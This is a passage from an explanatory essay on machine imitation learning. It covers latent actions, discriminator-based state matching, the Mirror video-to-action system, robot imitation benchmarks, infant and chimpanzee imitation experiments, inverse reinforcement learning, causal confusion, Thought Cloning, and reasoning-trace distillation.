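*LAFP* reports that studies consistently find that imitation improves significantly when only around 10% of the data has action labels. But 10% of web video would still be an enormous amount to label, so the practical question is how small the labeled share can be and still help.

Robotics researchers also use latent actions to help train a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, called LAPA. The model first learns to predict the latent code from an image and an instruction, using video without action labels. It then learns real robot actions from labelled data. The finished robot does not use the latent codes.

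These pipelines mostly copy what the video shows, including clumsy or failed attempts. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) tries to learn a policy better than the recorded behaviour by optimising over the codes. A better sequence of codes helps only if it still works after translation into physical movements, and the paper studies when that happens.

### Matching the states the demonstrator passes through

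A learner that can practise can also imitate without inferring the demonstrator's actions. In GAIfO, the learner acts while a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the learner's transitions from the demonstrator's. The learner earns a higher reward for transitions that look more like the demonstrator's. GAIfO uses reinforcement learning, but it is still imitation because the reward measures only resemblance to the demonstrator.

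Let c be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition from s to s′ came from the demonstrator. For an ideal discriminator trained on equal amounts of both kinds,

reward(s, s′) = log c − log(1 − c) = log [μ_E(s, s′) / μ_π(s, s′)]

where μ_E and μ_π are the shares of that transition in the demonstrator's and the learner's behaviour. Suppose that tilting the kettle over the cup makes up 4% of the demonstrator's transitions and 1% of the learner's. Then c is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If the learner overdoes it and reaches 8%, the reward becomes −0.69. It is zero when the two shares are equal.

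The discriminator compares transitions rather than single states, which matters because a learner can match the demonstrator's states while doing the opposite. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who moves clockwise around a circle. A learner moving anticlockwise visits every point just as often. Some researchers still match single states, because a slower or heavier robot may be unable to make the demonstrator's transitions.

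Matching the transitions can still leave the actions wrong. Burnwal and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with identifying the gap. When the world responds in the same way to learner and demonstrator, and the mismatch is the standard statistical measure known as KL divergence,

mismatch in states and actions = mismatch in transitions + mismatch in the actions behind each transition

If only one action can produce each transition, the last term is zero, and in principle the learner loses nothing by not having the action labels. When several grips produce the same visible movement, the learner can match the video exactly and still hold the cup differently from the demonstrator.

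These methods need no action labels, but they need a lot of practice. In the standard form, the learner cannot reuse transitions from earlier versions of its policy. Discriminators also tend to be unstable in training and need careful tuning. Hand-written measures of resemblance can reward the wrong behavior. Burnwal and colleagues describe a robot that has to put a pen in a box but can collect reward for moving to the box without the pen.

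### Generating a video of what should happen next

Video generators offer another way to use footage without actions. A *video planner* takes the frames so far and a description of the task and generates the frames that should come next. An inverse dynamics model, which in this setting researchers also call a video-to-action model, then supplies the actions. The calculation splits into two factors:

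p(next frame, action | history, task) = p(next frame | history, task) × p(action | history, next frame)

The planner provides the first factor and can learn it from video alone. The second factor does not depend on the task, so a single video-to-action model could in principle work for both making tea and folding laundry.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that systems of this kind still need significant paired video and action data from teleoperation or motion-planning software. Random movement cannot replace this data because it almost never produces a grasp. Even Pan-4B, a 2026 Minecraft agent trained on 500,000 hours of internet video, needed 2,000 hours of play with recorded actions.

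Their own system, Mirror, which came out of MIT in October 2026, learns the conversion through practice and uses no recorded actions from an expert:

1. The planner generates the next frames from those the agent has actually observed.
2. The video-to-action model, which starts out untrained, predicts an action to bring them about.
3. The agent adds random noise to the action and carries it out.
4. The model trains on the action the agent took and the frame that followed, whatever the plan was.
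5. The planner makes a new plan from the new frame.

A failed attempt is still a correct training example. If the plan shows the kettle rising but the arm knocks it over, the model learns which command knocks the kettle over. The noise keeps the model from settling on one action for everything and helps the agent get past steps it has not learned. When the agent first needs to mine a block, the planner keeps generating the same next step until a random variation in the agent's actions achieves it. An agent exploring entirely at random would first have to find the whole sequence of actions that leads to the block.

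Ryu and colleagues tested this guided practice on ten short written tasks in two unfamiliar Minecraft worlds. The agent succeeded in 42% of attempts with a video-to-action model trained on random movement, 64% with the self-trained model, and 71% with one trained on recorded human actions. It always chopped down a tree with the self-trained model but never with the one trained on random movement.

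In more open-ended Minecraft tasks, Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts after five hours of practice, compared with 95% for people. It built a waterfall and took a picture of it in 36% of attempts, compared with 100% for people. It never managed to make an animal pen or build a village house.

Over 140 hours of practice in the game's survival mode, Mirror learned to make a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of games and an iron one in 15.6%, but it found no diamonds. Besides the video, Mirror relied on human knowledge in the form of hand-written rules, which chose the next subgoal based on the agent's inventory and health because the planner could not cover an hour-long task by itself.

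Ryu and colleagues conclude that the planner is now the main limit. When they replaced it with an expert program playing ahead in a copy of the game, the self-trained agent found diamonds after about 80 hours of practice. But the quality of the conversion from video to actions also matters. The agent obtained diamonds in 5.5% of games when it used the ordinary planner and a video-to-action model trained on about 3,000 hours of recorded human actions. Ryu and colleagues explain that an imperfect conversion takes the agent into states that human players rarely visit, where the planner performs badly.

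Ryu and colleagues argue that errors do not compound in Mirror because each plan starts from what actually happened. This works only if the planner can continue from there, even after a mistake. Human Minecraft videos contain plenty of examples of mistakes and recoveries. The expert programs in the Atari games and simulated control tasks produced too few, so the team had to collect recovery examples with DAgger.

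Mirror did far better on those benchmarks than the method of Torabi and colleagues, which also learns from its own practice but has no plan. It also beat a discriminator method on Atari and simulated robot manipulation, and learned faster than it on a third set of tasks. When it followed a perfect plan, Mirror outscored its expert by 10% and 25% in two Atari games. The expert often pressed the fire button to no effect, and Mirror, which saw only the frames, did not copy those presses.

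Mirror has so far learned only in games and simulators, where mistakes do no physical damage. Ryu and colleagues also acknowledge that some actions have no visible effect, and they expect to need a small amount of recorded action data for these.

### What robots have learned from watching people

Robotics laboratories have mostly tested such methods on their own tasks and equipment, which makes the results hard to compare. In September 2026, Gu, Gupta and colleagues released a common test called RoboReel in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*. Its 2,000 videos show six people performing ten tabletop tasks, and half of the videos include irrelevant objects on the table. The team then rebuilt the table, objects and camera positions in a simulator, where a robot arm attempts the same tasks.

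The policies that take a video as input at test time were trained on 80 human videos and 100 simulated robot trajectories per task, then tested with new human videos. The best results came from two adaptations of π0.5, a vision-language-action model that already had extensive robot training. One used evenly spaced frames from the human video, and the other sampled more heavily near key moments, such as the hand making contact with an object. Their written instruction was always "complete the task", so they had to infer the task from the video and the scene. Each figure below comes from 60 attempts.

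| Task | Evenly spaced frames | Key moments | Key moments, with clutter absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 98% | 100% | 70% |
| Push a cube | 78% | 100% | 32% |
| Press a toaster lever | 83% | 88% | 27% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 32% | 47% | 25% |
| Put two toys in a basket | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Stack three cups | 12% | 8% | 12% |

The near-perfect scores are on tasks with lenient success criteria. The drawer counts as closed once the arm has pushed it through half of its open range, and the cube only has to move five centimetres in any direction. The cups, however, have to be stacked in the right order.

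Task length explains some of the difference. If the key-moments version could place any object as reliably as the bowl, it would place two in a row about 22% of the time, which is also its score with the toys. The other version did better with the toys than the same calculation predicts. Stacking cups also takes two placements, but its score is much lower, which suggests that the need for precision makes it harder.

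Gu and colleagues also tested PointPolicy, a method that trains on human videos alone. It tracks points on the hand and the objects in three dimensions and converts the hand's path into one for the gripper. It did well at pushing the cube and closing the drawer, and clutter hardly affected it. It did badly on tasks that required grasping and scored zero on the five longer or more exacting tasks. The arm usually moved to the right place but then failed to grasp the object. Its position was uncertain by two to three centimetres, and many of the surfaces to be gripped were only a few centimetres wide.

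To check the simulator, the team ran two of the policies on three tasks with a real robot. Success rates in simulation and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.92. This supports using RoboReel to predict which policies will do better on which tasks, but the correlation comes from only six pairs of success rates. If the pairs are treated as independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. A high correlation is also more likely when one policy is strong and the other weak.

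Despite the correlation, Gu and colleagues report that the success rates themselves still differ between the simulator and reality. The simulated objects also have standard values for weight and friction rather than their real ones. The rates depend heavily on the training set too. When the team trained the key-moments version on just three tasks, with fewer trajectories, it placed the bowl in every attempt instead of 47% of them.

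RoboReel also does not show how much the human videos contributed. The successful π0.5 versions were trained on 100 robot trajectories for each test task, on top of the robot data in their original training, so none of them had to learn a new task from video alone. PointPolicy needed no robot trajectories, but it could not reliably grasp anything. Gu and colleagues say that future work must establish whether human demonstrations reduce the need for robot data at all. One way would be to train the same policy on progressively fewer robot trajectories, with and without the human videos, and compare the success rates.

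## Copying the motion or copying the purpose

A robot trained on videos of tea-making could reproduce the path of the hand, the full cup at the end, or whatever the person was trying to achieve. Psychologists who study how children and apes learn have names for these possibilities. *Mimicry* reproduces the movements, so a mimic with an empty kettle would still lift and tilt it. *Emulation* reproduces the result by any means that work, for example by filling the cup from an urn. *Goal-directed imitation* aims at what the demonstrator intended, even if she failed. If she missed the cup, a goal-directed imitator would pour into it. *Overimitation* means copying steps that do nothing, such as tapping the kettle's lid before pouring.

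Behaviour cloning is closest to mimicry. Its loss gives a needless tap on the kettle's lid the same weight as the tilt that pours the water, so a faithful clone also overimitates. Methods that match only the visible states are closer to emulation, which is why Mirror did not copy its Atari expert's pointless presses of the fire button. Neither kind of method treats a spill as a failed attempt to pour.

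### What children and chimpanzees copy

Someone who fills a cup after seeing another person do it may have understood the other person's goal or may only have noticed the result. *The direct perception hypothesis* notes that, partly for this reason, researchers disagree about whether emulation requires any understanding of goals. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) avoided this problem by never showing the result.

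He tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects built for the study, one of which was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart. Ten others watched the adult pull three times, and each time one of his hands slipped off the end. Another ten saw no demonstration, and the last ten watched the adult handle the objects for just as long without doing or attempting the act. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

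Children who had seen only failures completed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, and those who had seen it done properly completed it in 38. The two control groups completed it in 12 and 10. When the children who had seen failures succeeded, they took 5.1 seconds on average from first touching the object, against 4.0 seconds for those who had seen the full act. The difference was not statistically significant, so they were not finding the act by trial and error.

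Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to sixty more children. Half watched a person's hands slip off it, and half watched mechanical pincers make the same movements and slip off too. In the first group, 60% of the children then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% in the second. Meltzoff concludes that toddlers interpret a person's movements in terms of goals, but not a machine's. He used only one object in this experiment and describes the device as a reasonable first approximation to the human movements, so some other difference between hands and pincers may have contributed. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* reports a further doubt, that the task may measure whether children recognise desires rather than intentions. Under either interpretation, the children who pulled the dumbbell apart did something they had not seen anyone do.

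However, toddlers sometimes copy movements that serve no purpose. One control group of ten children watched the adult do pointless things with the objects, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Nine of them copied at least one of these acts.

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested when infants copy an odd method. Their 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her holding a blanket round her shoulders with both hands, as if cold. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants in the first group touched the lamp with their foreheads (69%), but only 3 of the 14 in the second group did (21%). The experimenters suggest that infants assume an adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason, so the head may work better. If her hands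 are full, she has no choice, and the infant, whose hands are free, can simply press the lamp. *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) found the same pattern in younger infants, using a toy animal whose direct route was either open or blocked.

Later experiments have weakened this explanation. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reproduced the original gap, with 71% copying when the hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. But when the infants had time to get used to the adult with her hands occupied, 73% copied the head touch. The blanket may have distracted the infants in the original study, rather than showing them why the adult used her head. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found no significant difference, with 40% copying when the hands were visible and 50% when they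 were covered. With only thirty infants in the two groups, that experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its result is hard to reconcile with the original study's gap of 48 percentage points.

Researchers have even disagreed about the adult's goal. In one variant, the lamp stayed dark when she touched it, and fewer infants copied her. Paulus and colleagues, who designed the variant, took her goal to be the same as before, so they counted this result against the rational explanation. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* replies that her goal had changed from lighting the lamp to touching it.

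Older children copy steps even when they can see that the steps are useless. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes a puzzle box with one hole in the top and another in the front. The demonstrator pushed a stick into the top hole, where it hit a barrier and achieved nothing. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one that made the barrier visible.

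Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part. Those that started with the opaque box put the stick into the useless top hole in a median of 59% of their insertions, which fell to 6% with the clear box. Those that started with the clear box almost never used the top hole, and they mostly kept ignoring it with the opaque one. Sixteen children aged three and four copied the useless step with both boxes, even though the experimenter told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room while they tried. She did this because children in a pilot had told her that the game was about copying her.

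Chimpanzees poke sticks into holes without being taught, so in this experiment they may have learned only where to poke, not how. But they did copy one detail of method. The front door could be lifted or slid aside, and chimpanzees that had seen it lifted then lifted it in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that had seen it slid. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005), which used a procedure similar to Meltzoff's, also found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, whereas children often reproduced actions.

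Researchers have not settled why children overimitate. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* lists the possibility that they mistake the useless steps for necessary ones, and Horner and Whiten suspect that children are more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. Overimitation makes children less efficient than chimpanzees at the clear box, but it helps when the learner cannot tell which steps matter. A child who rinses raw beans before cooking them because her grandmother does may be removing dirt or preserving a superstition. If she dropped every step she couldn't explain, she would lose some that work. So a machine that copies useless steps is not necessarily below the human standard, but cloning does lack the toddlers' ability to abandon the demonstrated movement when the demonstrator was plainly failing.

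### Why behaviour alone does not fix the purpose

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard attempt to give machines something like the ability to copy a demonstrator's purpose. It looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. If it works, the result is more useful than a copied policy because it can be applied in new situations. For example, someone who knows that a person making tea wants it hot and with milk can find another way to make it in a kitchen with no kettle.

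However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero for everything always fits. If no outcome is better than any other, every action is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell therefore added requirements, such as preferring rewards under which the demonstrator's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

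A common alternative drops the idea that she always acts optimally and assumes only that she chooses better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over all available actions a′

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. The zero reward no longer explains everything, because it predicts that she will choose every action equally often. In the earlier example, the tea-maker added the milk straight away seven times in ten and waited the other three. The formula then requires

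β × [Q(milk now) − Q(wait)] = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85

The recordings determine only the product of β and how much more she values adding the milk now than waiting. If β is 1, that difference in value is 0.85. If β is 0.1, she cares ten times as much but chooses ten times less reliably. If β is −1, she prefers to wait but tends to do what she likes less. All three explanations fit the data equally well, though nobody would believe the last one about a real person.

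Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalized the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward R and a *planner* p, the process that turns rewards into behaviour, including its mistakes and biases. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the demonstrator's policy. For any reward, some planner turns it into π. So even an observer with a complete record of what a person would do in every situation can't infer what she wants without already knowing something about how she plans.

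A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero.
- The planner is perfectly rational, and the reward is 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst action, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

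Each of these absurd explanations needs only a description of the behaviour plus a line or two. We would accept the explanation that she wants pleasant tea but forgets the kettle when the phone rings, but it also needs an account of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this probably makes it more complex than the absurd ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it.

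Watching her in more kitchens, which would force different choices, would help only if the observer knew how rational she was. Otherwise, the new observations can't rule out any of the absurd explanations, because each already predicts her behaviour correctly in every kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from behaviour alone.

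Meltzoff's toddlers seem to have had such assumptions, and his experiment shows how much they relied on them. As he notes, the adult was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart, and he slipped on purpose. The children misread him, though they would have been right about almost anyone else. Gergely and his co-authors' explanation of the forehead touch depends on a similar assumption, that people use the most effective means available to them.

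A system that only has to behave as the demonstrator would doesn't need the right explanation of her behaviour, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour. The right explanation matters when the system should do what she was trying and failing to do. A perfect clone of the adult in Meltzoff's experiment would let its hand slip off the dumbbell every time. Language models have evidence that silent recordings lack, because people often write down what they want and why. But taking those statements as sincere is also an assumption about people.

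### Mistaking an effect for a cause

An imitator can also misidentify what in the scene prompted an action. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this *causal confusion* in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a policy is cloned from recordings of a person driving, and the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy may learn to brake when the light is on. But braking is what turns the light on, so a car that brakes only when the light is on will never start braking.

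A test on recorded driving would hardly reveal the fault. Suppose that in a recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light comes on and goes off one frame after the pedal moves. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. A policy that watches the road for pedestrians might well score lower, because people don't all brake at the same distance.

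A policy may therefore drive better with less information, because covering the dashboard forces it to rely on the road. De Haan and his co-authors produced the same effect in Atari games, where cloned policies played worse when the screen displayed the player's previous action.

More recordings of the same kind do not fix causal confusion, since the light and the brake go together in all of them. It helps to add examples in which the light does not match the correct action. In DAgger, an expert labels situations the learner encounters while driving, and can label a frame "brake" when a pedestrian is ahead and the car's brake light is off. De Haan and his co-authors reduce the amount of help needed by training a policy that can work from any chosen subset of its inputs, then using a few expert answers or trial runs to choose the subset.

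In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a system trained only on recordings can learn about causes. They accept that recordings may fit several causal explanations, but point out that a learner can pick up a method for telling them apart. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented, by changing variables and observing the results, and then used what it learned to reach a goal. When the trained agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data.

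A robot trained on recordings of people trying out unfamiliar kettles could learn to press each button in turn and watch for steam. It could then find the right button on a kettle that wasn't in the recordings. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models could learn strategies for experimenting from a few examples in the prompt and apply them to new problems, when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

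This reply holds only if the training data contain experiments and the learner is free to run its own when it matters. The driving example meets neither condition, because the recorded driver never tests what the light does and traffic is a poor place for the learner to test it. Written material is more promising because it includes laboratory reports and programmers' accounts of tracking down faults, and a model connected to a computer can often test a guess easily.

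### A test of purpose for robots

RoboReel tested whether robots could reproduce a task from human video. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the robot's surroundings can differ from those in the video before imitation fails. Its benchmark, released in August, has four levels, which the paper illustrates with a person steeping a teabag. The success rates below come from a real two-armed robot attempting five tasks that were absent from its main training. The average covers four policies, including XSkill and ACT, which also have their own columns. XSkill learns a shared code for skills that appear in both human and robot videos, and ACT outputs actions in chunks.

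| Level | What differs from the video | In the tea example | Average success | XSkill | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing important | The teabag is in the same place | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| L1 | The layout | The teabag is in front instead of on the right | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| L2 | An object's look or shape | Loose leaves replace the teabag | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| L3 | The kind of object and how to use it | Matcha powder, which needs mixing instead of steeping | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

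A mimic could succeed at L0 by repeating the movements, but at L3 the movements are wrong and the original result is out of reach, so only the purpose still applies. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current policies can handle a new layout or a similar object, and that the decisive barrier is having to use a different kind of object.

For most of the policies, the barrier is less sharp than the average suggests. XSkill accounts for about two-thirds of the fall from L2 to L3. The combined average of the other three policies declines gradually, from 0.38 to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.29, and ACT scores the same at L3 as at L2. The change of object may not have affected ACT, or ACT may have been failing for the same reasons at every level.

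The number of trials is also small. Each policy made five attempts per task and level at each of three training-set sizes, so each figure in its column comes from 75 attempts. That would be enough to establish XSkill's fall if the attempts were independent, but each task has only one replacement object per level. The L3 row therefore depends on five substitutions, and one or two awkward objects could account for much of the drop. However, real-robot results on tasks the policies had trained on show a similar pattern, with averages of 0.54, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.39.

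The pattern disappears in simulation, where Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen versions of nine models. After the same kind of fine-tuning, average success was 0.58 at L0, 0.55 at L1, 0.37 at L2 and 0.54 at L3. They suggest this is because the simulated L2 scenes also switched which arm had to do the work, and the L3 replacements could often be handled much like the originals.

The real-robot policies in the table had also received ten robot demonstrations of each task. Fine-tuning covered every level equally, so the policies had already seen a robot use the replacement object before the test. A stricter test of inferring a purpose is *zero-shot*, in which the policy gets the human video but no robot demonstrations of the task. Zhou and colleagues report in their summary that every model falls below 13% in this condition. That figure comes from simulation, where an automatic check scored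 the attempts and the best model reached 0.13. On the real robot, human judges gave XSkill 0.29. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the robots and the scoring differed.

The real-robot zero-shot results show no drop at L3 either. Averaged over the four policies and three training set sizes, success was 0.21 at L0, 0.21 at L1, 0.17 at L2 and 0.22 at L3. With scores this low at every level, the policies may be failing at something more basic than understanding the purpose.

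All these scores probably understate what the models could do with full training. To save computation and keep the comparison even, Zhou and colleagues froze the large pretrained networks that interpret the video or the instruction and trained mainly the parts that produce actions. In early runs without freezing, both the models that used video and those that used language did better.

The policies were at least using the demonstration. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the video with one of an unrelated task, ACT's success rate on familiar simulated tasks fell from 81% to 30%. The remaining successes suggest that ACT could sometimes infer the task from the objects on the table.

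The success rates don't show whether a policy failed because it misunderstood the purpose of the task or because it handled the object badly. Many of the failures Zhou and colleagues describe are physical, such as a gripper that closes too early or a thin spoon that slips out. When the task was to put a remote control into an unfamiliar container, some policies picked it up properly but released it too soon or in the wrong place, which could be either kind of failure.

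Meltzoff faced the same ambiguity with one of his objects, a plastic square that had to go over a peg. Five of the ten children who had seen only failed attempts did not manage it, but six of the ten who had seen it done did not manage it either, so the difficulty was in handling the square rather than in reading the adult's intention. The Imitator Game's closest equivalent to this comparison is its test of π0.5, a vision-language-action model that received a written description of the demonstration, including its intent, instead of the video. After fine-tuning, the model's success fell from 0.37 at L2 to 0.28 at L3 despite the stated intent. However, the description also listed the original motions, which no longer suited the new object.

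## Training on written-out reasoning

Text can state a person's reasons, while a recording of someone making tea shows only what she did. A worked solution sets out the steps that lead to a conclusion, so a model trained to imitate it might learn the steps as well as the conclusion. How much it can learn this way depends on how much of the thinking was written down.

### What writing leaves out

Suppose a student has to factor x² − 14x + 45, which means finding two numbers that multiply to 45 and add up to 14. She tries 3 and 15, gets 18, and moves on to 5 and 9, which work. She hands in only x² − 14x + 45 = (x − 5)(x − 9). She leaves out the failed attempt, which she made in her head or crossed out, because a teacher wants the answer and not the search. She also leaves out steps she never noticed, such as recognising at a glance that the expression was of a kind that factors, and she probably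 couldn't say why she tried 3 before 5.

A model trained on her page has to give a high probability to 5 right after "(x −", but nothing in the text shows how to find the 5. The model can recall the answer from a similar problem or search for it internally, using the fixed amount of computation it has for each token. If she had written out both attempts, the 5 would have been easier to predict, and the model would also have had an example of how to search in writing. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) also cites a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers that write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than transformers that have to answer at once.

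Robot demonstrations leave out even more. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R³*, point out that a teleoperated recording does not show why the operator chose a subtask, how she judged her progress, or how she decided to recover from a mistake. They suggest that a microphone could record her commentary as she works, but consider this too expensive for a large controlled study. Commentary would also miss anything she did without noticing.

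### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, proposed training agents on both actions and the thoughts that go with them. They had in mind the millions of hours of online video in which people talk while they play a game or do a job. Their agent has two parts. One writes a short thought, based on its mission, what it has seen so far and its earlier thoughts. The other chooses an action based on the mission, the observations and the current thought. Training minimises

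loss = Σ [−α log P(thought_t | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log P(action_t | mission, observations, thought_t)]

summed over all the steps t of a demonstration. The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning with the thought as an extra input, and the first applies the same loss to the thought itself. Hu and Clune set α to 2, so errors in the thoughts count double. If the agent gives the demonstrated thought a probability of 0.5 and the demonstrated action 0.8, the loss for that step is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.61.

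Hu and Clune tested their agent in BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, and its missions combine tasks such as unlocking a door or putting one object next to another. They trained it on a million demonstrations and compared it with a behaviour cloning agent and with an agent that had almost the same network as theirs but no training on thoughts.

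The Thought Cloning agent learned faster than both of the others and finished ahead of them. At the end of training, each comparison gave p = 0.008, the lowest value the two-sided test can reach with five runs on each side, which implies that every Thought Cloning run beat every run of the other two agents. Its lead over behaviour cloning grew on missions that were longer or more complicated than those in training. When Hu and Clune gave the agent correct thoughts in place of its own, it solved nearly all of the hardest missions, so its main difficulty was producing the right thoughts rather than acting on them.

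The data contain no person's thoughts, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Imitating Human Thinking". BabyAI comes with a hand-coded program that solves any mission, and Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate its internal states into English. For example, when the program was about to open a red door to look behind it, the rules produced the thought "open red door to explore". Hu and Clune acknowledge that the data are synthetic and present the work as a proof of concept.

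These thoughts are much better training material than human commentary would be, because there is one for every step and each describes the plan that caused the next action. The experiment therefore shows that imitating reasons helps when the record of them is complete and accurate. Hu and Clune occasionally inserted random thoughts and actions to make the data more realistic, and the method still worked. But random noise interferes less with learning than the omissions in human records do, because people tend to leave out the same kinds of steps.

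An early version of the agent also had compounding error in its thoughts. It had trained only with the program's perfect thoughts as input, and during testing it switched back and forth between wrong plans without trying anything new. Like the kart driver's imitator, it had never practised recovering from mistakes. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the program's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

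### Copying another model's reasoning

A model that already reasons well is a more plentiful source of written reasoning. Its reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, including checks and new attempts, and a developer can save them in full. In *trace distillation*, the developer collects traces and answers from this model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to predict both token by token.

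The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a well-known set of student models on traces from its reasoning model R1. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six of these students on arithmetic, syllogisms, two other kinds of logic problem and everyday judgements about causes. They compared each student with a version of the same network trained to follow instructions but not to copy R1.

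| Network | Average accuracy without R1's traces | Average accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 69.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 81.3% | 89.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 95.3% | 96.4% |

R1 scored 97.2%. All six students did better than their counterparts, and the small ones gained most, although the large ones had little room to improve. The gains were mostly on problems that can be solved in explicit steps. Average accuracy rose from 84% to 96% on syllogisms, but only from 65% to 67% on everyday causal judgements, where three of the six students did worse than their counterparts.

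The R1 students date from early 2025. More recently, Wu and colleagues tested a model that is shown a simulated table with eight coloured blocks and given a goal, such as arranging three of them in a V. The model writes some reasoning and a short instruction, and a separate controller with fixed weights moves a robot arm accordingly. Using demonstrations from another model, Gemini 3 Flash, they trained one copy of a four-billion-weight model on Gemini's reasoning and instructions, and another on the instructions alone. On the six kinds of task in the demonstrations, the two copies did about equally well, with average success rates of 43% and 42%. On eight other kinds of task, the copy trained on the reasoning succeeded 30% of the time and the other 25%, so imitating the reasoning helped more on new tasks, as it had in BabyAI.

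### Reconstructing reasons from actions alone

Some of the best demonstrators available are programs that write no reasoning at all, such as poker solvers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, try to supply the missing text. Their method asks a student model to explain the expert's action and keeps an explanation only if it makes the student more likely to choose that action. The student was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. It could not write useful explanations of poker at first, so the team began by training it on explanations from larger language models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. The method then runs as follows:

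1. The student sees a situation and a rough description of what the expert does there, such as "fold often, call sometimes, never raise". It writes eight explanations.
2. For each explanation, the student sees the situation and the explanation without the description, and gives its own probability for each action.
3. The method compares these probabilities with those the student gives after reasoning unaided, and scores the explanation by the improvement.
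4. It keeps the two best explanations, provided that their scores are positive.
5. The student trains to write those explanations from the situation alone, followed by the expert's exact probabilities. It also trains to write them when it has seen the description, which improves its explanations in the next round.
6. The process repeats from step 1, for up to three rounds.

Write x for the situation, z for the explanation, y for an action, p for the student's probabilities and π* for the expert's. The score is

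score(z) = Σ π*(y | x) × [log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)], summed over the actions y

Suppose the expert folds with probability 0.7, calls with probability 0.3 and never raises. Without an explanation, the student would fold with probability 0.4, call with 0.3 and raise with 0.3. After reading one explanation, that the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand, the student folds with probability 0.6 and calls with 0.35. The score is 0.7 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.35/0.3) = 0.33, so the explanation is a candidate for training. After reading another, that the opponent may be bluffing, the student folds with probability 0.3 and calls with 0.4. This explanation scores −0.12, so the method discards it.

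An explanation could also earn a high score just by containing the answer. The mathematics that Yang and colleagues start from includes a safeguard against this. It weights each explanation by

exp(score) × p(z | x) / q(z | x, y)

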